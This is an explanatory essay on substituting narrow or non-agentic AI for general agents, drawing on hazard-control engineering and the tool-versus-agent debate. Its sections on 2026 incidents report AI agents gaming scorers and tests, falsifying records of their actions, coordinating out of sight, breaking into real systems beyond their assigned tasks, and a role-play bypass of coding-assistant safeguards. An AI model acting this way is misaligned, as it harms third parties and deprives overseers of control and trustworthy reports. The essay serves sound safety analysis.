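# Replacing general AI agents with narrow or non-agentic AI as a safety measure

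## What substitution means in safety engineering

In safety engineering, substitution means replacing a hazardous thing with a less hazardous one that does the same job. Engineers rank it above guards, alarms, procedures and protective clothing, and consider it first. Some AI researchers want to apply the same rule to the most capable AI systems. Most safety work on those systems adds protections, such as training them to refuse harmful requests, filtering their inputs and outputs, and monitoring what they do. Substitution would replace general AI agents, which pursue goals across most kinds of task with little human involvement. Developers would instead build tools that inform a person who then acts, oracles that only answer questions, predictors with no goals of their own, or narrow models that handle one task or domain.

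The engineering rule is older than modern AI, and it asks for more than its one-line version suggests.

### Hazard, risk and the hierarchy of controls

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is guidance from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. The probability depends on who is exposed, whether something goes wrong, and whether people can avoid or limit the damage. A tin of solvent-based paint is a hazard wherever it stands, because its vapour can make people ill. The risk is small while the lid is on and large when someone sprays the paint in a closed room. People can therefore lower a risk by changing the hazardous thing itself, or by keeping it and changing the circumstances around it.

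The hierarchy of controls puts these options in order. The usual American version, in CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, has five levels. Here they are for the paint, with most of the details from HSE's *Construction hazardous substances*, the British workplace regulator's advice on solvents:

1. Elimination removes the hazard. The builder picks a cladding that needs no paint.
2. Substitution swaps in a safer alternative. The painter uses water-based paint.
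3. Engineering controls keep the hazard away from people. An extractor fan pulls the vapour out of the room.
4. Administrative controls change how people work. The site manager trains the painters and keeps everyone else out.
5. Personal protective equipment is what the worker wears, such as a respirator and gloves.

According to CDC, the top three levels work without much human effort, while the bottom two need constant effort from workers and supervisors. For example, a painter who relies on a respirator needs the right type of filter and a fit test, and someone has to change the filters on time. HSE warns that a filter made for particles will stop spray mist but let solvent vapour through.

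Nobody can say in general how much better each level is than the one below. Nix (2011), in *Understanding the Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide for machine designers, points out that one can estimate effectiveness only after choosing particular measures, and that even then it can be hard. The hierarchy is therefore a rule about what to try first, not proof that every substitute works better than every guard. For example, a good fan may well protect painters better than a badly chosen substitute paint.

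Guide 51 has a shorter version with three steps: inherently safe design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. Elimination and substitution both belong to the first step, along with any other change to a product's design or operation that removes hazards or reduces risks. The shorter list covers what a designer can do before the product is released, so it better fits AI developers, who mostly do not supervise the people who use their models. Guide 51 also requires designers to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behaviour. If users will predictably turn a harmless product into a harmful one, the designer has to deal with that at the design stage.

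### Why substitution outranks guards

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, is the engineer most responsible for this way of thinking. In 1977 he gave a lecture titled "What you don't have, can't leak". He later called his idea inherently safer design, which means avoiding a hazard instead of adding equipment to control it. In *Inherently Safer Plants*, Kletz distinguishes this from protection that works without being switched on. Fire insulation, for example, works without anyone's help, but it can fall off, or a maintenance crew can remove it and forget to put it back. Using a material that cannot burn removes the need for the insulation.

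The guide uses this ranking because protective measures built into the product are likely to keep working, while experience shows that even well-designed guards fail or people bypass them, and users may ignore instructions. The chemical industry's standard definition requires this permanence. As the National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) quotes it, a process counts as inherently safer only if the reduction in hazard is "permanent and inseparable" from it.

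Adding more guards is not equivalent to substitution, because all the guards can fail together. If three guards each fail once in a hundred times, and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million times. But a single skipped inspection or clever intruder can disable all three at once, so their failures are not independent and the real risk is higher. *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard reference work, says there is always some chance of every safety system failing at the same moment and causing a large accident.

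Changing the process itself can also limit how severe the worst accident is, whereas guards usually only make it less likely. The National Research Council explains that a plant can't release more of a toxic chemical than it holds, so holding less limits the release even if everything fails. This is probably the part of the argument that carries over best to AI. It is very hard to estimate how often the checks around a capable agent will fail. It is much easier to see that a model whose only output is a protein structure can't empty a bank account by itself, however badly the checks around it perform.

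By contrast, AI developers have so far relied more on checks of the finished product. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines "safety cases" for advanced AI, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. These mostly rely on tests done around the time of deployment. The paper notes that in aviation, the justification for flying an aircraft comes from engineering decisions throughout its development, and crash-free testing is only one part of it.

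### How substitution fails

The first standard failure is that the substitute brings a hazard of its own. Water-based coatings normally carry a lower risk than solvent-based ones, but WorkSafe New Zealand's *Surface coatings* warns that some are toxic or corrosive. Careful engineers therefore don't call something "inherently safer" without saying what it is safer than and with respect to which hazard. A change can reduce one hazard but increase another, or move the risk from one group of people to another, so all the hazards must be compared to tell whether the change is worth making. HSE's *Substance substitution* sets out a seven-step procedure that includes this comparison and ends, after the switch, with the employer checking how the substitute is working in practice.

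The other failure is that the old hazard comes back. For example, a painter might go back to the old paint because the water-based one dries too slowly in November. Nix calls this return to the original material the primary failure mode of substitution. He also says that hazards a designer has eliminated altogether seldom return to a machine, but can return to processes, services and workplaces. The difference seems to be how easily people can change the thing after it has been designed, and in that respect software is much closer to a workplace than to a machine.

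### Carrying the rule over to AI

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its developers begin with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. They usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The trained model still only produces text, so to make it act, a programmer adds a scaffold, ordinary software that feeds the model inputs, runs its outputs as actions (a web search, say, or a payment) and calls it again with the result. Such a system is an agent when it chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human involvement. A general agent can do this across most kinds of task.

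Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, take Guide 51's ranking and apply it to the most advanced general-purpose AI. They sort safety measures by how deep in the system they act:

| Level | Typical measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Filtering dangerous material out of the training text | Works unevenly across capabilities and behaviours |
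| Model | Further training on feedback; "unlearning" of harmful capabilities | Users can often bring the capability back |
| System | Monitoring; guardrails that block an output or action before it takes effect | Hard to keep up to date as models and uses change |
| Ecosystem | Documentation; incident reports | Helps other people respond, with little direct effect on the hazard |

Data-level measures rank highest because they limit what the model can do in the first place, which makes them the closest on the list to inherently safe design. Ziosi and colleagues are not confident that these measures deserve the top rank. Early evidence suggests that filtering can keep a model from learning a complex scientific subject but does not reliably remove simpler tendencies such as toxic language. If so, a developer can't choose measures in advance by their rank, which is the purpose of a hierarchy.

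All four levels assume a general-purpose model. Filtering the training text is like removing one toxic ingredient from the paint. Replacing a general agent with a different kind of system is a larger step and would rank above everything in the table.

Would it make people safer? For that, four conditions have to hold, and the two standard failures supply the first two of them.

The substitute must be less hazardous overall than the agent, including any hazards it adds. For example, an oracle that cannot act can still give a user instructions for making a weapon.

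The substitute must also remain narrow or non-agentic. If users can turn it back into a general agent, and have reasons to, the developer has only delayed the hazard.

A substitute must also still do the job. This is easy to forget with paint, where nobody wanted the solvent for its own sake. Petrol, however, is dangerous because it burns, which is also why people buy it. Similarly, if customers value AI agents because they act for hours without supervision, the usefulness and the hazard may be largely the same property, and a substitute will then have to give up some of both.

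Finally, the people who would otherwise have used an agent must adopt the substitute, and safer designs do not spread automatically. Kletz describes a compact rotating device for distillation that could halve the cost of the equipment it replaced. Very few were in use, even in the company that invented it, because operating managers doubted its reliability and project engineers would not risk a delay for a saving that was small relative to the whole project. An AI substitute that performs worse than an agent will be harder to get adopted than this device, which was both safer and cheaper. A developer that gives up agents also remains exposed to the risks from other developers' agents, whereas a workshop that switches to water-based paint protects its own painters regardless of what other workshops do.

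### Where the analogy is weakest

"Permanent and inseparable" fairly describes a change in a paint's chemistry, such as replacing a solvent base with water, but it rarely describes anything about an AI model on its own. Software is often easy to convert back. For example, a programmer can put a simple loop around a question-answering model in minutes, so that it carries out its own suggestions.

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering for software-controlled systems. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system in which people use software: the code, the operators, their organisation and the rules they work under. No design choice about the model can therefore secure safety alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise holds that safety engineering for AI must cover every part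 of the system and its wider context.

One of Dobbe's cases closely fits the substitution question. In 2016 a driver in Florida died when his Tesla, with its "Autopilot" feature on, failed to brake for a lorry crossing the road. Tesla maintained that drivers had to stay engaged and keep their hands on the wheel. American accident investigators found that the design let drivers disengage for long periods and use the feature in ways that went against the company's guidance. People could treat what was nominally a driver-assistance product as something close to a self-driving car, without changing any of its code.

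Dobbe adds two observations from the same tradition that suggest this is normal. Operators depart from the designers' procedures, often for sensible reasons such as lack of time or better knowledge of the work. Systems also tend to drift towards higher risk in predictable ways, with safety defences wearing away fastest where the pressure to save money is strongest. Both observations apply to a person who has to approve every step an AI tool recommends and who notices after a month that the recommendations are nearly always fine. An assessment of an AI substitute therefore has to cover who can access the model, what software they can put around it, and what they stand to gain by letting it act.

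## Autonomy, generality and capability, and the hazards that depend on each

Making an AI system narrow is different from making it non-agentic. A self-driving car is narrow because it can only drive, but it is autonomous because it can drive for hours without a human driver. A chatbot that only answers questions is general enough to discuss tax law, Portuguese grammar and plumbing, but someone else has to act on its answers. Replacing a general agent with a narrow one removes its generality, while replacing it with a chatbot removes its autonomy. Each change removes some hazards and leaves others, so the safer substitute depends on the hazard of concern.

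### The three properties

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a proposal from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, sorts AI systems by three properties:

- Autonomy is the ability to do many-step tasks, or take complex actions in the world, without much human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots have it. Image classifiers don't, and neither does GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023.
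- Generality means a wide scope, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained the system, and an ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 has it, and so does MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that masters many different games. Self-driving cars don't, and neither does AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.
- Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's o3 have it, while GPT-4 and Siri don't.

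"Capability" is a plainer word for the last of these, since the definition is only about how well the system performs.

The institute then counts how many of the properties a system has to a high degree, and proposes stricter legal requirements for higher counts. AlphaFold scores one, because it is better than any person at its task but is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3, an early language model, also scores one, for generality. The o3 model scores two. In February 2025 the institute wrote that only humans had all three. The best AI agents of late 2026 also seem to meet these definitions, because they can work unsupervised for a day or more, at an expert level, on many kinds of task.

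The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, uses the same scheme in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). He draws the properties as three overlapping circles and wants nobody to build anything where all three meet. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the same essay, gives examples of the least worrying systems, which sit in only one circle. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go, is capable. Systems in two circles are more useful and riskier. Aguirre doesn't think even the mildest of these are inherently safe, and compares an AI tool to a chainsaw and the alternative to a pet tiger.

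When choosing a substitute for a general agent, it matters more which properties the substitute lacks than how many. A self-driving car that drove as well as an expert human would have two of the three properties, autonomy and capability. A chatbot built on o3 also has two, generality and capability. But they pose different hazards, since only the car could run someone over and only the chatbot could explain how to make a nerve agent.

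### What each substitute gives up

A tool AI is not autonomous. It informs or assists a person, who decides and acts. This design does not require limiting its generality or capability.

An oracle has less autonomy than a tool because it can only answer questions. A tool might draft an email and put it in the outbox for someone to approve, whereas an oracle could only tell the person what to write. Most proposed oracles are still general and capable, and Aguirre lists "smart and general passive 'oracles'" among the systems worth building.

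A narrow model gives up generality but may keep autonomy and capability. Some substitutes give up both generality and autonomy. AlphaFold, for example, is a narrow tool that takes in a protein's sequence and returns a structure.

None of these gives up capability. A weaker general agent would also be less dangerous, but it would be a poor substitute because it would fail at the difficult work people want the agent for.

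Other writers use "tool AI" more loosely. Aguirre includes "competent but narrow and controllable agents", and the Future of Life Institute uses the term for any AI that people can control with a degree of assurance suited to its risk. Because these definitions already require tool AI to be controllable, they can't be used to investigate whether removing autonomy makes a system controllable.

### Agency is a matter of degree

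So far autonomy has been something a system either has or lacks. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, instead list four characteristics that make a system more of an agent, especially in combination:

- underspecification: how far the system can reach a goal without anyone telling it how
- directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person in between
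- goal-directedness: how far it behaves as if it were designed to achieve a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning: how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or look a long way ahead

Their example is a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, then searches for papers, selects them and writes the review itself. The user doesn't have to say which papers matter, and may not be able to.

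On this account, a machine can work alone without being much of an agent. Many factory robots run for long periods with no operator, but they affect only the product they are making. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works on the subject, adds memory to the list of features, since a system that forgets everything between sessions can't pursue a goal for long.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score systems from 0 to 5 on a similar list of properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Simulated environments count least, environments the system can affect only through people count more, and physical environments it can affect directly count most.

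| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The scores are two people's judgements, and the two language models in the table are now old, but the table does show that the properties vary separately. AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5 but affects the world less. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can have very different profiles, depending on the tools, memory and surroundings people give it. A developer can therefore lower a system's agency without changing the model.

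"Non-agentic" can mean that a system can't act directly on the world or that it has no goals. Directness of impact mostly comes from the scaffold around the model, while goal-directedness and planning come at least partly from the model's training. If a developer trains a model to complete long tasks and then removes the scaffold, the resulting chatbot can't act directly, but it may still choose its words to best serve some goal. Training a model to have no goals is a different and more ambitious substitution.

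*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this point to tool AI in general. It argues that engineers can't make a model a docile tool just by wanting it to be one, because training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model. On some programming tasks, it made the tests pass by returning the expected answers instead of writing a program that worked. Nobody had asked it to do that, but training rewards cheating whenever the grader misses it. This is a good reason not to assume that a model has no goals just because people use it through a chat window. It doesn't show that every way of training a capable model has the same effect, since the page's examples all come from models that developers had trained to complete tasks.

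### Six hard cases

A route planner looks quite agentic by most of these measures. The driver gives it a destination, and it works out the route itself, planning many turns ahead to minimise the journey time. But it can't steer the car, so it is a tool. If an engineer connected it to the car's steering, it would become part of an agent without any change to its planning code.

AlphaFold is the easy case. It has no task beyond one prediction and takes no actions.

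A chess engine is a narrow agent that pursues its goal relentlessly and plans its moves better than any human. Aguirre notes that a top engine makes moves nobody could predict, but won't generally do anything except play chess. Its only outputs are chess moves, which can't affect anything outside the game. So a system can be highly goal-directed and still harmless if everything it can output is harmless.

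Narrowness alone is a poor guide to how much damage a system can do. A self-driving car, for example, is no more general than a chess engine in any way that matters here, but it acts in a much larger environment, and its outputs move a heavy vehicle through traffic.

A chatbot that makes one web search and shows the user the results is close to a tool, but one that browses freely for an hour is an agent, however it is marketed. Every search is an action, and the chatbot may take dozens before anyone sees an answer. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki by AI agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents' task allowed them to read the web but not to write to it, yet they found a way to write and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident.

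A coding agent that runs its own programs is a general agent, even though it looks narrow because it does one kind of work. The underlying model is usually general, and code can do nearly anything that a computer can do. CircleID reports that attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, for an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations in September 2025. They got past its safeguards partly by telling the model to act as a cybersecurity employee. An assistant that only suggests a few lines for a programmer to accept or reject is a tool, which is probably what most people had in mind when they first called coding assistants tools.

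### What agents did in 2026

In 2026 several developers found that their AI agents had entered outside computer systems without permission during testing. The largest case involved OpenAI, which was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI.

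OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They took part even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions to get past a check that OpenAI apparently never built.

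The investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The exact numbers could therefore be somewhat off, but the main events are not in doubt.

Anthropic reported four incidents with its own Claude models. In each, the model was told in a cybersecurity test that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and it broke into real systems. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most Python software comes from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.

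In July, Anthropic favoured explaining the incident as an honest mistake about what was real, rather than recklessness, because Claude Mythos 5 had kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The company changed its mind in September, after its researchers had rerun the model from points in the middle of the incident, with the evidence edited to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had simply been mistaken, better evidence should have changed its behaviour sooner. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as "recklessness", combined with reasoning biased towards whatever allowed the task to continue.

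The company's Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the test included it. It went ahead much less often when researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, so the attack was at least partly a mistake.

In its four incidents, Anthropic found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to hide anything. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. The assessment does not cover a separate British evaluation that, according to Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, found deception as well as unauthorised actions online. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had by then recorded 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users'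 intentions, left test environments or faked results.

These conditions were unusual because the developers had told the models to attack computers, and Anthropic's models had run without the safeguards that come with its products. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. That is probably right about break-ins, but similar problems may occur in ordinary use. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) tested agents on realistic tasks and found that they behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of those where the request seemed harmless. The models tested were from 2025, so the rates for current ones may be quite different.

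### Bengio's account of the causes

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, traces these behaviours to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate text by people pursuing their own goals, so it picks up patterns that serve those goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for reasoning its way to correct answers, completing tasks with software tools, and pleasing human raters or AI systems that stand in for them. After training ends, the model keeps behaving as if it were still being rewarded.

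Bengio draws several predictions from this. A model that earns approval by pleasing people will flatter them, because people often rate flattery above the truth. Staying in operation and gaining control of its surroundings help a model with almost any goal, so it may do both without being asked. Agents whose goals overlap have a reason to cooperate, as the OpenAI agents did. Larger models with more training are better at finding ways to reach their goals, so he expects the behaviour to get worse as capability grows, unless developers change how they train their most advanced models.

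He offers these as hypotheses, and they fit the incidents well. Anthropic's evidence is more mixed. The company found no single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common over the course of reinforcement learning. Adding exercises aimed at good behaviour to that training reduced biased reasoning. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic warns that the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the copy was a simulation. So severity doesn't rise with every new model, and better training seems to help. But 30% is still far too high, and a developer that must find and fix each bad tendency in turn is relying on a guard, in the sense used in the hierarchy of controls.

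If Bengio is right about the causes, the choice of substitute matters a good deal. Taking away an agent's scaffold would have prevented every incident above, but the tendencies he blames for them would still be in the model when someone built a new scaffold.

### Which hazard needs which property

The following table sorts five hazards by the properties they require. The sorting is based on reasoning about how each kind of harm comes about, not on measurements.

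| Hazard | What it needs | If the system loses autonomy | If the system loses generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | All three properties | Mostly removed | Removed, unless its one domain supplies the means of escape |
| Reckless pursuit of a task | Autonomy, and enough capability to do damage | Removed | Confined to one domain |
| Misuse | Capability in a harmful domain | Reduced, as the user must do more of the work | Removed only if the domain is harmless |
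| Persuasion | Capability at influencing people | Mostly remains | Removed if the output can't sway anyone |
| Plain error | None | Remains, but a person may catch it | Remains, within one domain |

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct an AI system or shut it down. To cause this, a system would have to act without someone approving each step, and be capable enough to defeat the people trying to stop it. It would also need several different skills, such as breaking into computers, obtaining money and persuading people. This is the argument that the hazard depends on autonomy, capability and generality together, and that replacing general agents with either narrow or non-agentic AI would therefore remove it.

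Loss of control depends less clearly on generality than on autonomy. A computer worm can do only one thing, yet it can spread beyond its author's control. People eventually stop worms because a worm can't invent a new plan when they patch the vulnerability it exploits, but a narrow agent that was very good at hacking could. Narrowing a system therefore protects against loss of control only if its domain excludes the skills it would use to escape, as protein modeling does but cybersecurity does not.

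The test suite *AM-Bench* (2026), which measures how often models misbehave when they act as agents, gives some evidence that hazards depend on autonomy. Misbehavior rates vary widely, averaging 36.3% for Grok 4.20 and 33.1% for DeepSeek-R1. Rates were near zero when a scenario contained neither a threat to the model or its goals nor an opportunity to act on one. Removing autonomy removes most of these opportunities, but not all, because an oracle can still influence the people who read its answers.

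The Anthropic incidents most clearly show reckless pursuit of a task, where the system does what someone asked but causes damage along the way because it gives too little weight to anything else. This hazard requires autonomy, since a person who had to approve each step would presumably have refused to let the system upload the malicious package. It doesn't require generality. A trading bot that keeps selling into a falling market is reckless in the same way, and an agent trained only for cybersecurity could well have done what Claude did. Making an agent narrow limits where the damage happens, which helps a lot if the agent only plays chess but very little if it controls a power grid.

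A model can be misused if it is good at something harmful, even if it is neither autonomous nor general. Aguirre concedes that AI tools also carry this risk. A criminal who once had to recruit a team of chemists might get much of the same help from a chatbot, and he wants strict limits on which models developers release openly. Generality and autonomy make misuse worse, though. Generality lets one model serve many kinds of wrongdoer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm from a single family of models, including fraud, surveillance, influence operations and biological misuse. Autonomy reduces the work wrongdoers have to do themselves. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work without direct human control. With only a chatbot's advice, the same attackers would have needed many more hours or many more people. Removing autonomy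 therefore reduces misuse but doesn't eliminate it. The reduction is mostly in harms that take a lot of routine work, and is much smaller when the user lacks only a short piece of expert advice.

Persuasion works entirely through people, so a system needs no power to act. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) makes the general point that chatbots often cause harm when users act on what they produce, while agents can also cause it directly. The flattery that Bengio describes happens in ordinary conversation, and he notes that the consequences are sometimes tragic, because a chatbot can confirm and amplify a user's false beliefs. Narrow systems can influence people as well. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media do one job, and Chan and colleagues cite work in which a simple predictive system could improve its results by changing what users wanted instead of by predicting it better.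 What removes this hazard is an output that can't sway anyone, such as a protein structure or a weather map. (Even a weather map changes what people do, of course, but nobody has much reason to worry about a model that talks people into carrying umbrellas.)

A system can make ordinary errors without being autonomous, general or capable, and more capable systems usually make fewer of them. Autonomy matters because errors accumulate when nobody is checking. Aguirre points out that if a task has 20 steps that must all go right, and each is 97% reliable, the whole task succeeds only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54). If a person checked each step and caught half the errors, each step would be 98.5% reliable and the task would succeed about 74% of the time. This gain depends on the person really checking, which the Tesla drivers who stopped watching the road were supposed to do but didn't.

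Overall, the table supports removing autonomy to reduce hazards caused by the system's own actions, and restricting the system to a harmless domain to reduce hazards caused by its users. People who worry mainly about loss of control and people who worry mainly about bioweapons can therefore reasonably want different substitutes for general agents.

### The same model with and without autonomy

The best way to check this sorting would be to run the same model as a chatbot and as an agent and compare the harm. Three studies from 2026 come close to doing this.

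Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested two open models on simulated bank transfers. The rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get round the limit. As a chatbot, the larger model, Llama 3.1, never advised breaking the rules. With a tool for making transfers, the same model broke them or tried to in 63% of plain requests and 85% of ambiguously worded ones. In one case, when a user asked for a transfer of $2,000, the chatbot refused, citing the limit, but the agent sent $1,000 twice.

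The result is partly true by design, because a chatbot with no transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, but replacing an agent with a chatbot is supposed to work this way. More surprisingly, the model could state the rule correctly and then break it, so tests of a chatbot's answers may be weak evidence of how the same model behaves as an agent. Both models were old and fairly weak by 2026 standards, and the smaller one, Mistral 7B, broke no rules on plain requests even with the tool.

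The other two studies looked at misuse. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) gave the same model the same harmful requests, changing only whether they were in a chatbot or an agent format. The model refused 58% of the requests in the chatbot format and 3% in the agent format. The study also examined a pattern of activity inside the network that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in chat. The pattern was less reliable on agent inputs, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

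Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, used newer models and got more varied results. They tested four GPT models alone and in five scaffolds built for scientific work. They made each of 50 requests for ways to make chemicals more harmful three times, and counted a request as a success if any of the answers gave real help. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 helped with 2% of the requests on its own and with between 2% and 72% inside the scaffolds. GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four, was no more helpful to direct requests in any scaffold than it was alone.

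The researchers also tried an automated attack that keeps rewording a request in response to the model's answers. It worked 2% of the time against GPT-6-Luna alone and 8% to 30% of the time against the same model in a scaffold. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 2% without a scaffold to between 38% and 60% with one. But the attack worked against GPT-5.2 56% of the time without a scaffold, and one scaffold lowered this rate by 20 percentage points.

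Misuse does not depend on autonomy, but these two studies suggest that an agent can pose a greater misuse risk than that alone would predict. An agent does more of a wrongdoer's work, and in many cases it is also less likely to refuse. A plausible explanation is that developers have taught refusal mostly in the chat format, and that this training carries over only partly to agents. If so, the extra hazard comes from a gap in training that developers can close, and GPT-6-Luna's results on direct requests are consistent with their having begun to do so. Lee and colleagues say they don't yet know which parts of a scaffold cause the change.

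None of the three studies measured loss of control, the hazard that most concerns many supporters of substitution. This kind of comparison may be unable to measure it, because the chatbot cannot take the actions that would show that control had been lost.

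## Oracles and planning tools: the hazard in an answer

A chatbot that can't upload a malicious package to a public repository can still write the package and tell someone where to put it. An answer does harm through the person who acts on it. If a developer removes an agent's ability to act, the remaining hazard depends on how the system picks its answers and whether readers can tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers were arguing about this long before capable chatbots existed.

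### Karnofsky's case for tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, a research group now called MIRI. The institute expected AI to become far more intelligent than people, and wanted to work out how to build "Friendly" AI, an agent whose goals people could safely let it pursue. Karnofsky thought it had overlooked an easier option. That part of his criticism, republished as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, has four premises:

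1. Software can plan well without being an agent. Google Maps considers several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings. The program has nothing to gain by tricking anyone.
2. A planning tool and an agent start with the same calculation, which finds the action that scores highest on some measure, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action. A tool displays it, with its likely effects and the alternatives that also scored well.
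3. Programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it. Karnofsky believed this was true of nearly all software at the time. IBM's Watson, for example, spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could just as easily have listed its best candidates with their scores.
4. This will also be true of general AI, because intelligence seems to consist of listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any. He was not highly confident of this.

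If all four hold, people could have a very capable general AI as a tool that caused little more trouble than a map. They could inspect its reasoning without worrying that it was deliberately misleading them, and could even use it to work out how to make agents safe.

Karnofsky also answered the objection that a planner needs data, and that gathering data is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool can treat its data as fixed and, if more would help, recommend that someone collect it. Another objection was that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He thought anyone so reckless would also ignore whatever the institute discovered about safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

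### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, replied the same year. He argued mainly that the difficulty lies in the calculation, which the tool and the agent both perform.

Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program. It turns the user's request into a measure of success, predicts the result of every possible action, and reports the action that scores best. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody knew how to write the parts of this program that interpret what the user wants, predict consequences, search for plans, or explain the result.

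Even Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, and there are vastly more possible plans for curing a disease. A planning tool has to use shortcuts to find promising plans, so what it returns depends on those shortcuts as well as on the measure it uses to score plans. The measure also has to include everything people care about, because a search for high scores will sacrifice anything left out if that raises the score. A route planner's measure leaves out almost everything, but this rarely matters, because drivers already know what driving down a road involves. People would have no such knowledge about a novel plan for ending an epidemic. The designer of a powerful planning tool therefore has to specify "good" so that the best-scoring plan is one people would want, which is the same problem the designer of an agent has.

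Karnofsky's safeguard is that a person reads the plan before anything happens, but Yudkowsky doubted that reading would be enough. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but the full justification for it was a tree of billions of positions. If an AI offers a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm just by reading it that the protein will fold as predicted.

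Requiring explanations that the user understands can create another hazard, because the program then has to search through possible explanations and predict how the user will respond to each, and the designer has to decide how to score the responses. If the program scores explanations by how closely the user's beliefs end up matching reality, it can improve the match by changing reality. For example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to deal with an illness, and the program answers that nothing will help. The patient gives up treatment and dies, so the prediction matches the outcome and no money is spent on treatment. If the program instead scores explanations by how well things turn out after the user acts, a lie that gets the user to do the right thing will score higher than a truth the user would ignore.

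This problem arises only if the program predicts the reader's reaction and uses that prediction to choose what to display. Google Maps does neither, and Karnofsky's design could avoid the problem too, by ranking the plans first and then displaying the winner in a fixed format. A fixed format works well for a route, but it would explain a plan with ten thousand unfamiliar steps less well. Such a plan needs an explanation fitted to the reader, and fitting it creates an opportunity to manipulate them.

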